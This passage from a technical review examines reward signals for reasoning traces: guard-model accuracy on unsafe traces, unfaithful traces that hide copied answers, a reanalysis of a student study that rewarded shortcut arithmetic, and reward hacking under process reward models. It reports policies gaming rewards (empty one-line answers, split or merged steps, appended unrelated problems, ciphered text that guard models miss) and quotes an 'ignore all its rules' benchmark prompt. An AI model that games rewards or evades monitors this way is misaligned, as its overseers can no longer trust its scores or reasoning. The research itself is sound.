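A simpler alternative is to use the label itself as the reward, which removes the small and often accidental differences in score within each class. A probability keeps those differences, but it measures the guard model's confidence, not the severity of the harm. Li and colleagues assign 0.5 to a partly harmful trace, whereas a reward of 0.5 from the formula means that the guard model assigns equal probability to safe and unsafe. A reward of 0.8 also doesn't guarantee that 80% of responses with that score are safe. To check, a developer would have to group responses by score and have people label a sample from each group.

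A classifier can also score each step, and the developer must then choose how to combine the scores. Suppose one trace has ten steps, each with an unsafe score of 0.1, and another has a single step with a score of 0.9.

| Rule | Ten steps at 0.1 | One step at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Maximum | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Summing the step scores can make a long, mostly harmless trace count as more unsafe than a short, harmful one, so a policy could raise its reward by writing more. Averaging them lets padding dilute a single harmful step. Taking the maximum avoids both problems but is sensitive to false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flags 4% of safe steps and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one step in 56% of safe twenty-step traces.

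In Li and colleagues' comparison, existing guard models performed better when applied to a trace one window at a time. The best of them reached an F1 of 85.3%, compared with 92.5% for ReasoningShield applied to the whole trace.

### How well current guard models judge traces

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) reports the broadest test so far, using 1,993 English and Chinese prompts from two public collections. The harmful prompts cover nine risk categories and ten attack methods, and the harmless ones come from real chatbot conversations. Four models answered the prompts: Qwen3-8B, Gemma-4-E4B, and a version of each edited to suppress refusals. Removing cases with a missing reasoning trace or answer left 5,000 triples of prompt, trace and answer.

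Three other models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-Plus and Kimi-K2.5) labelled each part and quoted the passage that supported their verdict. The majority decided the label. If none of the models in the majority had quoted the text exactly, a person relabelled that part. In the final labels, 57% of the prompts, 46% of the traces and 45% of the answers were unsafe.

Wu and colleagues then tested 18 guard models. The table gives F1 scores in percent. The last row, calculated from the shares of unsafe text, shows what a program would score if it flagged everything.

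| Guard model | Prompts | Traces | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 88.27 | 84.26 | 86.11 |
| PolyGuard-8B | 91.17 | 82.57 | 84.15 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 73.14 | 63.08 | 65.95 |
| Average of all 18 | 75.75 | 66.31 | 70.53 |
| Flagging everything | 72.6 | 63.0 | 62.1 |

Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard-8B was the best guard model at judging traces, scoring only about two points lower on them than on answers. But the average guard model scored barely higher than a program that flags every trace, and Llama Guard 3 only matched that program.

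That last result matters for Lee and colleagues' experiment, which used Llama Guard 3 as its guard model. Llama Guard 3 missed unsafe traces much more often than it flagged safe ones, so a reward based on it would leave many unsafe traces unpunished. They also used it to measure harmful responses on three of their four safety benchmarks, so those measurements were not independent of the reward.

The guard models received the prompt together with the trace, so even the best score may partly reflect the prompts. If the 57% share of unsafe prompts also held among the 5,000 triples, and every unsafe trace followed an unsafe prompt, a program that copied the prompt's label onto the trace would have a precision of 81%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 89%, higher than any guard model's. Both assumptions favour this program, so 89% is probably too high, but a score of 84% is still weak evidence that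 a guard model can tell a safe trace from an unsafe one for the same prompt.

Guard models did worse on traces for the benchmark's encoded prompts, which use schemes such as Base64 or a cipher that shifts each letter. YuFeng-XGuard-8B's F1 fell to 38.85% on these traces, and two of the three Qwen3Guard models scored zero. A policy under pressure to evade a guard model would not need to invent a cipher if it could already write in one.

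Wu and colleagues also tested whether guard models could locate the unsafe passage. Only four of the 18 explain their verdicts, and the best, again YuFeng-XGuard-8B, scored 14.88% on traces. The score measures how many words an explanation shares with the labellers' quotations, so a correct explanation in different words would also score badly. When people judged ReasoningShield's explanations for 120 risky traces, they found that 89.2% pointed to the right evidence. The two figures come from different models and tests, but the gap is large enough to suggest that word overlap understates how often guard models find the right passage.

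### The limits of labels made by models

People relabelled 1,000 of Wu and colleagues' cases and agreed closely with the benchmark's labels (Cohen's kappa of 0.84). If agreement is the same for traces alone, people's labels differ from the benchmark's on about 8% of traces. YuFeng-XGuard-8B's labels differ from the benchmark's on about 15%, so some of its apparent errors may be errors in the benchmark. A test with labels of this quality could not establish that a classifier was right 96% of the time.

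Some of the disagreement is a matter of judgement. In one of the benchmark's examples, the prompt tells the model to ignore all its rules and then asks which psychological strategies people might misuse to intimidate others. The trace lists guilt trips, appeals to authority and similar tactics. The benchmark labels this unsafe, while YuFeng-XGuard-8B described it as general and educational. Wu and colleagues count this as a failure of the guard model, although a reasonable person could agree with the model.

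Another possible source of error is that many of the models are related. The three guard models with the best scores on traces all derive from Alibaba's Qwen models, as do one of the three labellers and two of the four models that generated the traces. Wu and colleagues attribute the result to the strength of the Qwen models, which may be right. But related models may also classify traces in similar ways, which would raise the guard models' scores without making them more accurate.

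The labellers also had the advantage of reading the prompt, trace and answer together, while the guard models judged the trace without the answer. If a refusal in the answer made a labeller more lenient towards the trace, the guard models could not have accounted for it.

### Rare unsafe traces and false alarms

Almost half of the traces in Wu and colleagues' benchmark are unsafe. A model with thorough safety training may produce far fewer unsafe traces, and a larger share of the classifier's flags would then be wrong. For example, suppose a classifier is right 96% of the time on both safe and unsafe traces, and 40 of 10,000 traces (0.4%) are unsafe. It would flag about 38 of the unsafe traces and about 398 of the 9,960 safe ones. In total it would flag about 4.4% of the traces, and only about 9% of those flags would be correct.

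The next table gives the share of correct flags for this classifier and for YuFeng-XGuard-8B, which missed 13.65% of the unsafe traces in the benchmark and wrongly flagged 15.77% of the safe ones.

| Classifier | 46% of traces unsafe | 0.4% of traces unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Right 96% of the time | 95% | 9% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 82% | 2% |

If 0.4% of traces were unsafe, the first classifier would have to flag fewer than four in a thousand safe traces for half of its flags to be correct.

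This makes a change in the flag rate hard to interpret. If the rate rises from 4.4% to 6% during training, unsafe traces may have increased from 0.4% to 2.2% of all traces. Or they may have stayed at 0.4% while the false alarm rate rose from 4% to 5.6%, perhaps because the policy started using a word that the classifier associates with danger. People would have to read a sample of the flagged traces to tell which had happened.

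False alarms don't necessarily send training in the wrong direction. If they occur at random among safe traces, the expected reward is 0.04 + 0.92*p*, where *p* is the true rate of unsafe traces. The policy gradient still points towards unsafe traces, at 92% of its full strength and with more noise. But classifiers rarely err at random. Suppose that all the false alarms come from safe traces containing a particular phrase, which appears in 4% of the policy's output. By the *p*(1 − *p*) rule for a single logit, the gradient towards that phrase is initially nearly ten times as strong as the gradient towards unsafe reasoning. The policy may therefore learn the phrase first. Experiments have since shown policies that raise a score without reasoning any better.

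### A trace may not show how the model found its answer

Even a perfect classifier would assess only the text of a reasoning trace, and a model can write a careful trace for an answer it reached in a different way. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced such traces. They trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning and hid the correct answer in the prompt as the problem's ID number. In one problem, the model has to count the ways to arrange seven books under certain conditions. It multiplies 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 in its trace and gives the result as 48. The product is 96, but 48 is the correct answer to the problem and the number hidden in the prompt. A reader who did not check the multiplication would think the solution was sound.

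In a second version, the answer checker accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. The model learned to work through the problem as usual and then put a minus sign in front of its result. The trace may well describe the calculation accurately, and the trick appears only in the answer, so a classifier that reads only the trace has almost nothing to detect.

Wang and colleagues labeled these cases without relying on anyone's reading of the trace. For the hidden answer, they replaced it with a wrong number and checked whether the model failed. For the minus sign, they regraded the same response with a correct checker. These labels are based on what the model does when the loophole changes or disappears, but the researcher has to know the loophole in advance.

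### Measuring effort instead of wording

To detect shortcuts without knowing the loophole, Wang and colleagues measured how much of its trace a model needs. (Their method's name, confusingly, is also TRACE.) They cut the trace off after a certain percentage, insert the marker that ends the reasoning, and force the model to answer. For mathematics they sample five answers at each cut and record the average reward. The score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of the trace kept:

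$$S = \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{R} \mid \text{first fraction } u \text{ of the trace}\right] du$$

Here *R̂* is the reward used in training, loophole included. A model that needs its working earns little until the end, while a model that copies a hidden answer can earn the reward almost at once. With invented numbers, the two might look like this:

| Share of trace kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
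|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works out the answer | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Copies the answer | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |

The threshold is the model's average score before reinforcement learning, on the assumption that the model was not yet exploiting anything. A response that scores higher counts as a shortcut.

Wang and colleagues compared the effort test with a larger language model that checked the full traces for signs of cheating. When the answer was hidden in mathematics prompts, the effort test reached an F1 of nearly 1.0 on a 3-billion-parameter model, while the monitor, Qwen2.5-72B, levelled off at about 0.7. In programming tasks, the prompt contained an openly marked solution and an instruction to admit any use of it. On these tasks, the effort test scored about 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter monitor scored less than 0.1. Trace length did not help detect cheating,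 because it changed in much the same way in models that cheated and models that did not.

These are good results for a method that ignores the wording of the reasoning, but the test depends on loopholes being much easier than the tasks, as these artificial ones were. The test also fails when a model writes no reasoning to cut. One small model learned to earn its programming reward without writing any, and Wang and colleagues had to leave it out of that comparison. Because the test measures effort, it also cannot detect a recipe for a poison or a stated plan to deceive.

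The test of cutting traces short would need to change before it could check whether a reward for guesswork had made a model guess. That reward depends on the wording of the trace, so cutting the trace changes the text that the classifier scores. A researcher could instead record the model's answer, as an earlier version of the test did when it checked whether a shortened trace led to the same answer as the full one. Early cuts should change the answers of a model that really guesses much less often than those of a model that has only added "at a guess" to its usual working. The problems must be hard, because a capable model may know that 41 times 31 is 1,271 before it writes anything, and would then look like a guesser even if it carefully showed its working.

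## An experiment that rewarded shortcut reasoning in arithmetic

In 2025 Worden and Shin, students at Stanford University, tried to train a language model to take shortcuts in multiplication. They trained a classifier to recognise shortcut reasoning, then used its score as the reward for PPO on a model that normally works out its answers. The classifier flagged at most 0.5% of the model's traces before training and at most 0.6% afterwards, and accuracy fell only slightly. Worden and Shin took this as a sign that the model's reasoning is robust. The training may also have been too weak to change the model, and the details they give fit that explanation at least as well.

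The study is a final report for a Stanford course on deep reinforcement learning and was not peer reviewed. Stanford's *CS 224R Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives 9 June 2025 as the deadline, about six weeks after proposals were due. According to Stanford's *CS224R Custom Project Guidelines* (2025), a course assistant graded each report, and assistants were not allowed to look at students' code. The work did not have to meet the standard of a machine learning conference. Each student got $100 of cloud credit for homework and the project, which was supposed to buy more than 200 hours on a graphics processor.

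The result could still be correct. Under the guidelines, students were to explain why an idea succeeds or fails, whatever its performance, so they had no obvious reason to oversell a positive finding. But the training run was probably short because the budget was small, and the grading would not have caught a coding mistake, such as a reversed sign.

### The set-up

Worden and Shin began with 10,000 labelled traces of two-digit multiplication, some careful and some with shortcuts. They fine-tuned BERT on these traces, and the resulting classifier labelled 96% of the held-out traces correctly. They also prepared two sets of 2,000 traces with different prompts. The prompts for one set put the model under time pressure, which should encourage guessing, and the prompts for the other asked it to verify its work, which should discourage guessing.

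Only 8,100 multiplications of two two-digit numbers exist, or 4,095 if 41 × 31 and 31 × 41 count as the same, so some problems must appear more than once in the 10,000 traces. Unless the students kept all traces of a problem on the same side of the split, the classifier may have been trained on some of the held-out problems, and the 96% figure would then slightly overstate how well it handles new ones.

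The policy was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that learned to reason step by step when DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned it on text written by its much larger R1 model. The habit that Worden and Shin tried to break therefore came mostly from training in reasoning, so a failure to break it would provide little evidence about training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

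They ran PPO with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, batches of 16 responses and a limit of 200 tokens per response. The limit is tight because a model of this kind can easily use several hundred tokens on a simple sum. A response that reaches the limit may stop before it gives an answer, and would then count as wrong even if its working was careful.

### The results

The table gives the share of traces that the classifier flagged as unsafe, and the change in the share of correct answers.

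| Prompts | Flagged before training | Flagged after training | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.4% | 0.3% | −0.2 points |
| Time pressure | 0.5% | 0.6% | −0.2 points |
| Verification | 0.2% | 0.3% | −0.2 points |

The changes in flagged traces differ in direction and are implausibly small. With 500 single responses, one response is 0.2 points, so the fall in accuracy amounts to one more wrong answer per set. A change of 0.1 points would be half a response, so the percentages of flagged traces can't be counts out of 500. They may be averages of the classifier's probabilities, or they may come from a larger number of responses. An average probability of 0.4% would not mean that 0.4% of the traces contained a shortcut, because a classifier that gave every trace a score of 0.004 would produce the same figure.

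The figures are also surprisingly low for a classifier with 96% accuracy. If it were equally accurate on safe and unsafe traces, false alarms alone would put the rate near 4%, about ten times the reported figures. Perhaps nearly all of its errors were missed shortcuts. If half the traces were unsafe, a classifier that raised no false alarms and missed 8% of shortcuts would also be 96% accurate. Or the students' later recalibration, prompted by false alarms, may have made the classifier flag far fewer traces. In that case it may have missed many real shortcuts both before and after the training, and the true rate could be well above 0.4%.

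The time-pressure row is the most informative of the three because the prompt and the reward should both have pushed the model towards guessing, yet the classifier flagged almost nothing. If its verdicts are right, the model rarely guesses under time pressure, but that was already true before reinforcement learning. Only the difference between the columns is evidence about the reward, since the 0.5% in the "before" column reflects the model's response to the prompt alone.

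### Which way the reward pointed

Worden and Shin say that they inverted the classifier's score to produce the reward, and that more unsafe traces earned a higher reward. These descriptions are consistent if the score originally measured safety. If it measured unsafety, inverting it would have rewarded careful reasoning, the opposite of what they intended.

The classifier the students cite seems to measure unsafety. *BERT Probe for Unsafe Reasoning Detection*, by the Hugging Face user ksw1, describes a small BERT model for detecting "unsafe" patterns in mathematical problem-solving and gives a few lines of code for running it. The code stores the second of the model's two outputs as "prob_unsafe", so a high value means an unsafe trace. A reward for unsafe reasoning could therefore use this value without inverting it. The students may have used different code in training, such as a function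 that returned a safety score.

A sign error is easy to make. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes one that was introduced when the researchers reorganised their code, and they noticed it because the model's output became so bad. A sign error in this experiment would not have caused a noticeable change. If the reward was in fact one minus the probability of unsafe reasoning, the model started close to the maximum reward, because it already wrote traces that the classifier rated as safe more than 99% of the time. The flagged rate would then have stayed near 0.4%, as it did. If the sign was correct, the rate could have stayed there because unsafe traces were too rare to reinforce. The published results therefore cannot show which reward the model received.

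The average reward at the first step would show whether the reward favoured unsafe reasoning (close to 0) or safe reasoning (close to 1), but Worden and Shin do not include a reward curve.

### What the classifier had learned to recognise

The classifier relied heavily on keywords. For instance, it flagged traces containing the word "just", which a model can use in a sound calculation ("now I just add 41"). Worden and Shin noticed the problem and recalibrated the classifier afterwards. Recalibration usually changes a classifier's scores or the threshold for a flag, but not which of two traces scores higher, so if a careful trace with "just" scored above a careful trace without it, it would still do so.

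*bert is only very slightly better than regex as a cot*, a forum post by mild-rgb, suggests that this weakness is common in small classifiers. mild-rgb used ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, to read the reasoning of a model that had become misaligned through fine-tuning on medical advice. The classifier detected the misalignment only slightly better than a search for certain strings of characters. Word-based classifiers had slight success, largely because some prompt topics produced more misaligned answers and also left recognisable words in the reasoning. This explanation doesn't apply directly to multiplication problems, which all share a topic, but it shows how a classifier can score above chance without recognising the behaviour it is supposed to detect.

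A second weakness in the data is that the unsafe examples also had wrong answers, so the classifier could learn to associate "unsafe" with wrong products, with the wording of a shortcut, or with both. It might then give a low score to a shortcut that reaches the correct answer, such as a guess that 41 times 31 is 1,271. Used as a reward, the classifier might favour errors over guesses, and a model that made more errors without guessing would look like a success.

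Separating the two would require training data that includes shortcuts that lead to correct answers and careful calculations that contain a slip. Both are easy to produce in arithmetic, because a program can put the correct product at the end of a trace that skips the working, or change one digit in a correct calculation.

The code published by ksw1 also cuts the text off after 128 tokens, which would matter if Worden and Shin used it for the reward. Nothing the policy writes after that point affects the score. BERT splits a number like 1,271 into at least three tokens, so a calculation uses up 128 tokens quickly. A trace that works carefully through the first partial product and guesses the rest could score the same as one that is careful throughout, and the reward would not train the policy to change anything after the cutoff.

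The other detail concerns how the code computes the probability. The classifier has two outputs, *z*₀ for safe and *z*₁ for unsafe. A model with the usual training objective for two classes gives the probability of the unsafe class as

$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_0}+e^{z_1}} = \sigma(z_1 - z_0), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The code instead computes σ(*z*₁), which ignores *z*₀. If *z*₀ is 1 and *z*₁ is 0.5, the classifier's probability of unsafe reasoning is 0.38, but the code returns 0.62, which would count as unsafe at a threshold of one half. This may not be an error, because the code's formula would be correct for a classifier trained with a separate yes-or-no objective for each output. If it is an error, it could account for some of the false alarms that made recalibration necessary.

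If the students recalibrated the classifier after the reinforcement learning, they trained the policy with one score and measured it with another. The policy could have learned to write "just" in every trace and raised its reward considerably, yet looked unchanged in the results because the recalibrated classifier no longer flagged the word.

### Was the reward too sparse?

Worden and Shin offer two technical explanations for the lack of change. One is that the reward was sparse, meaning that the policy rarely received any. This is plausible because, if about 0.4% of traces were unsafe, one would appear in a batch of 16 only about once every sixteen steps, and policy gradient theory predicts very slow progress from such a low starting rate.

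The reward was a probability, though, so every trace received some reward. How much ordinary traces affected training depends on how far their scores differed and on a detail of the implementation. Suppose a batch contains no shortcuts, eight traces score 0.01 and eight score 0.03, and the critic (PPO's value model) predicts 0.02 for all of them. The advantages are then −0.01 and +0.01. A real shortcut with a score of 0.95 would have an advantage of 0.93, so the other traces contribute very little by comparison, and the reward is sparse in practice.

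However, many PPO implementations rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard deviation of 1, which magnifies small differences as GRPO's division does. The same sixteen traces would then get advantages of −1 and +1, and with this classifier the difference could well come from a word such as "just". The policy would get a strong training signal unrelated to shortcuts, and over enough steps its wording should change.

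These two cases would look different in the training records. An older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, for a widely used library for this kind of training, lists the mean, standard deviation and distribution of the reward among the crucial values to watch. Scores that were nearly all close to zero, with a rare exception near one, would support the sparse-reward explanation, while a continuous spread of scores would count against it.

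The same library's documentation, Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, also recommends supervised fine-tuning before PPO, so that the training data resemble what the policy already writes. DeepSeek-AI had already fine-tuned the model in this way, but on careful reasoning. Fine-tuning on traces with shortcuts would have helped, because a reward for a rare behaviour needs that kind of warm start, but Worden and Shin don't report doing any.

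### One score for the whole trace

Their other explanation is that the classifier scores a whole trace while PPO updates the probability of each token, so PPO might fail to credit the tokens that earned the reward. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) notes that common implementations give the learned reward only to the last token and zero to all the others, apart from the KL penalty. It suggests this may be why PPO performs below its potential, and proposes a separate reward for every token.

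PPO does have a way of passing the reward back to earlier tokens. As *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, a procedure called generalised advantage estimation combines the rewards at the single tokens with the critic's predictions. If future rewards count in full, the formulas are

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

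Here *r*ₜ is the reward at token *t*, *V*(*s*ₜ) is the critic's prediction of the reward still to come, *T* is the last position, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. After the last token, *V* is zero. δₜ is positive if token *t* turned out better than the critic had predicted.

With λ at 1, the critic's predictions after token *t* cancel out. Apart from the KL terms, each token's advantage is then the full final score minus the critic's prediction at that token.

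With λ at 0.95, a common setting, the result depends on the critic. A critic that has learned nothing might predict the same value everywhere, in which case all the δ terms except the last are zero and the advantage shrinks by 5% for every token further from the end. Fifty tokens before the end, it is 7.7% of its value at the last token. At the start of a 200-token trace it is about 0.004%, so a shortcut near the beginning would receive almost no credit.

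A trained critic removes most of this problem. Once it has learned that traces containing "roughly" tend to score well, its prediction rises as soon as the word appears, so δ is positive at that token and the token gets the credit. But the critic can learn this only from high-scoring traces, so it had little to learn from if there were few of them. A version of the students' second explanation could therefore be right, but it depends on the first, because the credit would stay near the end of the trace only if the reward were rare or the run short.

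The mismatch is weak as a general objection. Worden and Shin wanted to reward a property of the whole trace, and the classifier scored the whole trace. *Back to Basics* (2024) argues that training does not need to model partial responses, because the policy's own tokens are the only thing that changes between the prompt and the end of the text. Earlier work also succeeded with a single score per text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* used learned rewards to make a model write with positive sentiment or vivid physical description, and to summarise articles. Even *DPO Meets PPO* claims only that the usual method is less effective than it could be, which would explain slow progress but not a policy that doesn't change.

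### Robust reasoning or weak training

Worden and Shin believe the model's reasoning withstood the reward for shortcuts. Some of their evidence supports this. The model kept working out its sums under three kinds of prompt, including one that invited it to hurry, and its accuracy hardly fell. It had also learned from many careful examples, which may have made the habit hard to remove.

However, the model may have faced little pressure to withstand. The strength of the pressure is unknown because Worden and Shin do not give the number of training steps or the weight of the KL penalty. A learning rate of 10⁻⁶ is not unreasonable in itself. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* uses 3 × 10⁻⁶ in an example command meant only to check that the program runs, with a much smaller model and 10,000 responses. In batches of 16, 10,000 responses would take 625 steps and include about 40 unsafe traces at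 a rate of 0.4%, while a run of 50 steps would include about three.

The number of steps also limits how far the parameters can move. With Adam, the usual optimiser, each step changes a parameter by at most roughly the learning rate, so 50 steps at 10⁻⁶ would change it by at most about 0.00005. Across 8 billion parameters, changes of this size could still add up to a change in the model's behaviour. If the students saved memory by training only a small set of added parameters, as is common with models of this size, 10⁻⁶ would be a very low rate and a short run would do almost nothing.

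The best evidence that the training had little effect is that the share of flagged traces did not jump, even though the reward was very easy to exploit. The classifier responds to keywords such as "just", so the policy could earn more reward by writing that word more often, without getting worse at multiplication. In a run strong enough to test the model's reasoning, the policy should have learned this trick early on. This argument fails if the students recalibrated the classifier after the training, because the new scores could then hide the trick. Counting how often "just" appears in the traces before and after training would take a few minutes and would be more informative than the published percentages.

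The two explanations lead to different expectations about several other measurements, assuming that the reward had the intended sign.

| Measurement | If the training acted and the reasoning resisted | If the training barely acted |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the starting model | Clearly above zero | Close to zero |
| Use of "just" and similar words | Probably more frequent | Unchanged |
| A reward for some harmless habit, same settings | The habit becomes common | The habit stays as rare as before |
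| A much longer run with larger batches | Shortcuts stay rare | Shortcuts become more common |
| A warm start that raises shortcuts to 5% | The rate stays near 5% or falls | The rate rises well above 5%, given enough steps |

The first measurement needs no new experiment, since training libraries normally record the KL divergence. A low value can rule out a substantial change in the model, but a high value would not show that the reward caused the change, because random differences between scores can also move a policy. The last two measurements could support both explanations at once. If shortcuts became common only after ten times as many steps, the original run was too weak and the model's habits were also hard to change.

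The most helpful measurement would be a positive control that rewards a harmless habit. Weights & Biases' *Transformer Reinforcement Learning* describes a suitable example, in which GPT-2 completes film reviews, a sentiment classifier scores them, and PPO trains the model to write positive ones. Each step uses 256 reviews, sixteen times Worden and Shin's batch size, and the whole process takes about two hours on a single graphics processor. A control for the arithmetic study would keep the 8-billion-parameter model, the prompts and all the settings, and change only the reward.

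A reward for shorter traces would test whether the program works at all, because traces in every batch vary in length, but not whether the same settings can make a rare behaviour common. To test that, the rewarded habit should start out about as rare as the shortcuts, such as a harmless phrase that appears in 0.4% of traces. If the phrase spread and the shortcuts did not, Worden and Shin would have good evidence that careful arithmetic is hard to train away. Their report also names other models but gives no results for them, so repeating both runs on a second model would show whether the finding extends beyond the first.

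## Experiments in which the score rose and the reasoning did not improve

In the arithmetic experiment, neither the classifier's outputs nor the model's accuracy changed much. In other experiments, the reward rose, sometimes to its maximum, while the reasoning did not improve or got worse. Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, where process reward models score each step and the final answer provides an independent check. Those rewards were meant to favour good reasoning, but reinforcement learning optimises a score whether it is meant to favour good or bad reasoning, so a reward for unsafe reasoning can fail in the same ways.

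### From a definition to a curve

A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy raises it and lowers the true reward. Almost any imperfect proxy is hackable when every possible policy counts, but Skalse and colleagues proved that for a finite set of policies, some pairs of different, non-constant rewards are unhackable. A training run passes through only a finite number of policies, so a flawed classifier may do no harm on those.

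*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the proxy gap for a response *y* to a prompt *x* as the true reward minus the proxy reward. If a classifier scores every response 0.2 too high, GRPO removes the error when it subtracts the group's average, so even a large gap can be harmless. The danger comes from gaps that differ between responses to the same prompt. The survey argues that strong optimisation finds these gaps by pushing the policy towards text that was rare in the classifier's training data.

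Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how this plays out over a run in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let a large reward model stand in for human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised policies against the smaller ones. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The true reward, measured from its starting value, then followed

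$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. The reward peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and is back at its starting value at *d* = e^(α/β). That is about 2.7 times the distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. For best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest score, the formula was *d*(α − β*d*), and the peak lies halfway to the point where the gain is gone.

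These curves are now mainly of historical interest. They describe learned scores for whole answers from an older generation of models, and nobody fitted them to reasoning traces. Later work has found the same general shape. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2024) links the decline to drift away from the reward model's training data and proposes an ensemble of reward models as a remedy. However, the decline is not always smooth, and policies trained on process reward models can collapse within a few dozen updates. The initial improvement may also be missing if the policy is too weak to solve the problems.

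### A process reward model as the only reward

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train the small general-purpose model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. The only reward was the score from a process reward model. They tried two such models and separately tracked the policy's accuracy.

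The two reward models turn step scores into one number in different ways. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B estimates, after each step, how likely the solution is to succeed, and the reward was its estimate after the last step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B identifies the first error, so the reward was the lowest step score.

With the Skywork model, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8. Accuracy stayed near zero, peaking at 3 to 4%, or about one problem in a set of thirty. The policy learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions.

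With the Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. For every problem, the policy wrote "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." and stopped. This sentence contains no mathematics and therefore no mistakes to penalize, while adding a mathematical step could lower the minimum score but never raise it. The collapse also persists because a group of identical responses gives GRPO nothing to reinforce.

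This was hard to predict from tests on fixed texts. Tiwari and colleagues had used GPT-4o to alter existing solutions in eight ways and measured the change in score. Those tests used the 7-billion-parameter version of the Skywork model instead of the smaller one.

| Change to the text | Qwen model | Skywork model (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Changing the numbers in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
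| Adding an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |

By these figures, the Qwen model was better at evaluating solutions, since its scores were unaffected by wording and responded strongly to errors. (For solutions paired with the wrong question, Skywork did better according to the paper's text, but Qwen did better according to its table of averages.) Yet the policy completely exploited the Qwen model. The tests never covered the kind of text that the policy settled on, because none of the eight alterations produced a solution with no content.

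### Separating style from content

A policy that writes wrong solutions with high scores might still have learned something about mathematics. To find out, Tiwari and colleagues measured how much of the Skywork reward depended on wording. They used problems from the 2025 competition, which were not in the training set:

1. They scored solutions by the original policy. The average was 0.246.
2. They scored solutions by the trained policy. The average was 0.641, a gain of 0.395.
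3. They rephrased the trained policy's solutions, keeping the mathematics the same, and scored them again. The average fell to 0.472.

Rephrasing removed 0.169, or 43% of the gain, and Tiwari and colleagues attribute this part to style. If the gain had come from better mathematics, rephrasing should have made almost no difference.

The 43% is a rough estimate because the comparison leaves out rephrased solutions by the original policy. Rephrasing may slightly lower the score of any text. If it lowers the score by 0.02, as it did on average for the larger Skywork model, style accounts for 38% of the gain. The smaller model used in training may be more sensitive to rephrasing, which would reduce style's share further.

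The other 57%, which Tiwari and colleagues call the content component, doesn't measure better reasoning either. It includes any feature that remains when a solution is reworded, such as its length or an impressive method applied wrongly. Because accuracy on the training problems is still so low, most of the 57% probably comes from features like these.

The same test would work for an experiment that rewards guesswork. A researcher could remove phrases like "at a guess" from the trained policy's traces, keep every step of the calculation, and score the traces again. If the score fell to its level before training, training would have changed only the policy's wording.

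### A weak policy on very hard problems

The low accuracy is weak evidence against the reward models, because the policy could solve almost none of these problems before training. With a success rate of 1%, a group of 16 responses contains a correct solution only about 15% of the time. Even a perfect reward model would have had few correct solutions to reinforce, so accuracy might have stayed low with any reward. The rise in the score is much stronger evidence, because an accurate reward model would have kept giving low scores to wrong solutions.

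Tiwari and colleagues also did not include a reward for correct answers, which developers often combine with a learned score. They don't report the weight of the KL penalty or how many times they repeated each run. A heavier penalty might have prevented the collapse to a single sentence, because the original model would almost never have written that sentence as its complete answer.

### When the number of steps affects the reward

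A more capable policy can benefit from this kind of reward. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward model that writes out a check of each step before judging the whole solution. Reinforcement learning raised the policy's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 34.5% to 47.4%, while training on correct answers alone raised it to 43.9%. The improvement over the starting point is clear, but the lead over that baseline is not large. On two of the benchmarks, both thirty-problem exams, it is one extra problem each.

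Getting there took some repairs. Rahman and colleagues describe three ways in which the policy exploited earlier versions of the reward.

| Reward | What the policy learned to do | Why this paid |
|---|---|---|
| Final verdict, with no check on format | Attempt the problem, then add an unrelated problem that it could solve | The reward model judged the added problem |
| 60% final verdict, 40% share of steps judged correct | Split simple operations into many small steps | Trivial steps raised the share |
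| Partly a sum of step rewards, each divided by the number of steps | Put the whole solution into a single step | One step judged correct earned the full step reward |

In the first experiment, which was the most damaging, the training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 steps with the two process reward models, while accuracy on the test problems dropped to nearly zero. A third reward model, which judged only the answer, seemed to work until about step 400 and then failed suddenly, so a 300-step run would have missed the failure.

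The remedy was an automated rule that gave a response no reward unless it had exactly one marked answer and one boxed result, with no text after the answer. This works well against a known trick, but it does not change the reward model's judgement.

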